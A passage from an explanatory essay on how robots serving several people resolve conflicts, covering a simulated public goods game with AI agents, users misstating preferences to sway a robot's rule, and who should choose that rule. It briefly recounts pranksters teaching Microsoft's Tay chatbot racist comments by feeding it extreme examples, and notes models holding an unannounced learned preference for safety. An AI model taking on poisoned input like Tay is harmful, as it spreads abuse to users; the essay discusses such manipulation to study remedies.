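A robot can also try to discourage free riding. *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026) announced a Michigan State University study of this idea in the journal *npj Complexity*. The research paper, *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024), describes a simulated population of 1,024 players, each with a fixed probability of cooperating. No people took part, although the university's announcement refers to "human players". Over 10,000 generations, more successful players left more copies of themselves, with occasional random changes.

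The players met in groups of five. Each could put 1 unit into a shared pot, which the game multiplied by r and divided equally among all five. A player who contributes gets back r/5 of that unit, so a selfish player contributes only if r is at least 5. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's partners with agents and compared three policies.

When the agents always contributed, there was more in the pot, but the simulated players were no more willing to contribute. When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute and still held back themselves. Only agents that copied the player changed the incentive. If two of a player's four partners copy her, her contribution brings in two more, so she gets back 3r/5 and gains once r reaches 5/3, or about 1.67. If a share ρ of her k partners copy her, the condition is

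r ≥ (k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

This is a group version of the reciprocity that sustains cooperation between two partners. It depends on agents copying one player perfectly and immediately, and on each player taking a turn being copied. A single robot working with four people can't copy them all. If it matches their average contribution, it adds only a quarter of a unit for each unit a person contributes. The threshold then drops only from 5 to 4, so one reciprocating robot has much less influence than one might expect from the simulations.

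The result for agents that always contribute fits better with evidence from people, because the program's generosity made little difference in the group experiment by Mutzner and colleagues.

### When people misstate their preferences

Users who learn how a robot resolves conflicts can gain by misstating their payoffs. Suppose the flatmate doubles all her stated payoffs in the example with the three plans. A robot that maximises the total now vacuums briefly, and her true payoff rises from 1 to 3. If the robot protects the worst-off person, the cook can gain by halving her stated payoffs. She then looks badly off, so the robot switches from an equal division to the middle plan, and her true payoff rises from 4 to 7.

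Neither trick works against the Nash rule, because the rule ignores the scale of each person's payoffs. In the pantry software, which only approximates that rule, rescaling one person's payoffs changed at most 1.5% of assignments. More selective lies still work. If the flatmate claims that the middle plan is worth 1 to her instead of 3, its product drops to 7 and the robot divides the hour equally, which gives her 4.

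Users can manipulate the other methods too. In the self-negotiation system, suppose the robot is helping Bob when Alice, who has a small child, interrupts. If Bob has falsely ranked old age at 5 and small children at 1, his side will refuse to give way, and the first-come rule lets him keep the robot. With honest ranks, he would have lost it. Reichert and colleagues check some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass to confirm that someone is late for a flight, but nobody can check a person's values this way. In the argumentation system, users can inflate the importance of their reasons, and Civit and colleagues leave detecting this to future work.

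*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people. Roughly, the theorem shows that under any rule for choosing an outcome, people can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences, unless the rule lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. The paper cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

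Their remedy is to learn from choices that have real consequences for the person making them. If the robot learns the flatmate's priorities from how she spends her own free hour, she would have to spend it cleaning to exaggerate how much she cares about clean floors. In a simple vote with three people and three options, the share of cases open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the direct consequences of a choice mattered as much as the final outcome. An earlier paper by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) also discusses charging people for the loss their stated preferences cause others. That could work between companies sharing a robot, but probably not between flatmates.

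### Who chooses the rule

If nobody chooses a rule for the robot, it may follow one it learned in training. In one scene from the tests by Han and colleagues, a robot finds spilled water in a hallway and a woman crouching there in tears. It can dry the floor or comfort her. The models usually preferred safety, which would favour drying the floor, and people in the house might never learn that the robot had this preference.

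Designers also influence the outcome when users can set their own preferences. Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that designers may build their own ethical views into the list of reasons that users rank, and they suggest involving ethicists and user groups. Their system also excludes unregistered people from the negotiation because they have no profile.

Giving the decision to an expert also has a drawback. Civit and colleagues note that giving a caregiver's medical arguments more weight could improve decisions but override the patient's autonomy. One answer is to limit the extra weight to medical questions. A caregiver may know better than the patient whether another test is safe, but not whether the test is worth a missed appointment.

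At home, the people who live with the robot can agree on a rule for settling disputes before one arises, when they don't yet know whom it will favour. Strangers in a station can't do this, so the robot's operator has to choose the rule for them. The operator could at least display the rule and let people challenge a decision, since otherwise someone may switch the robot off.
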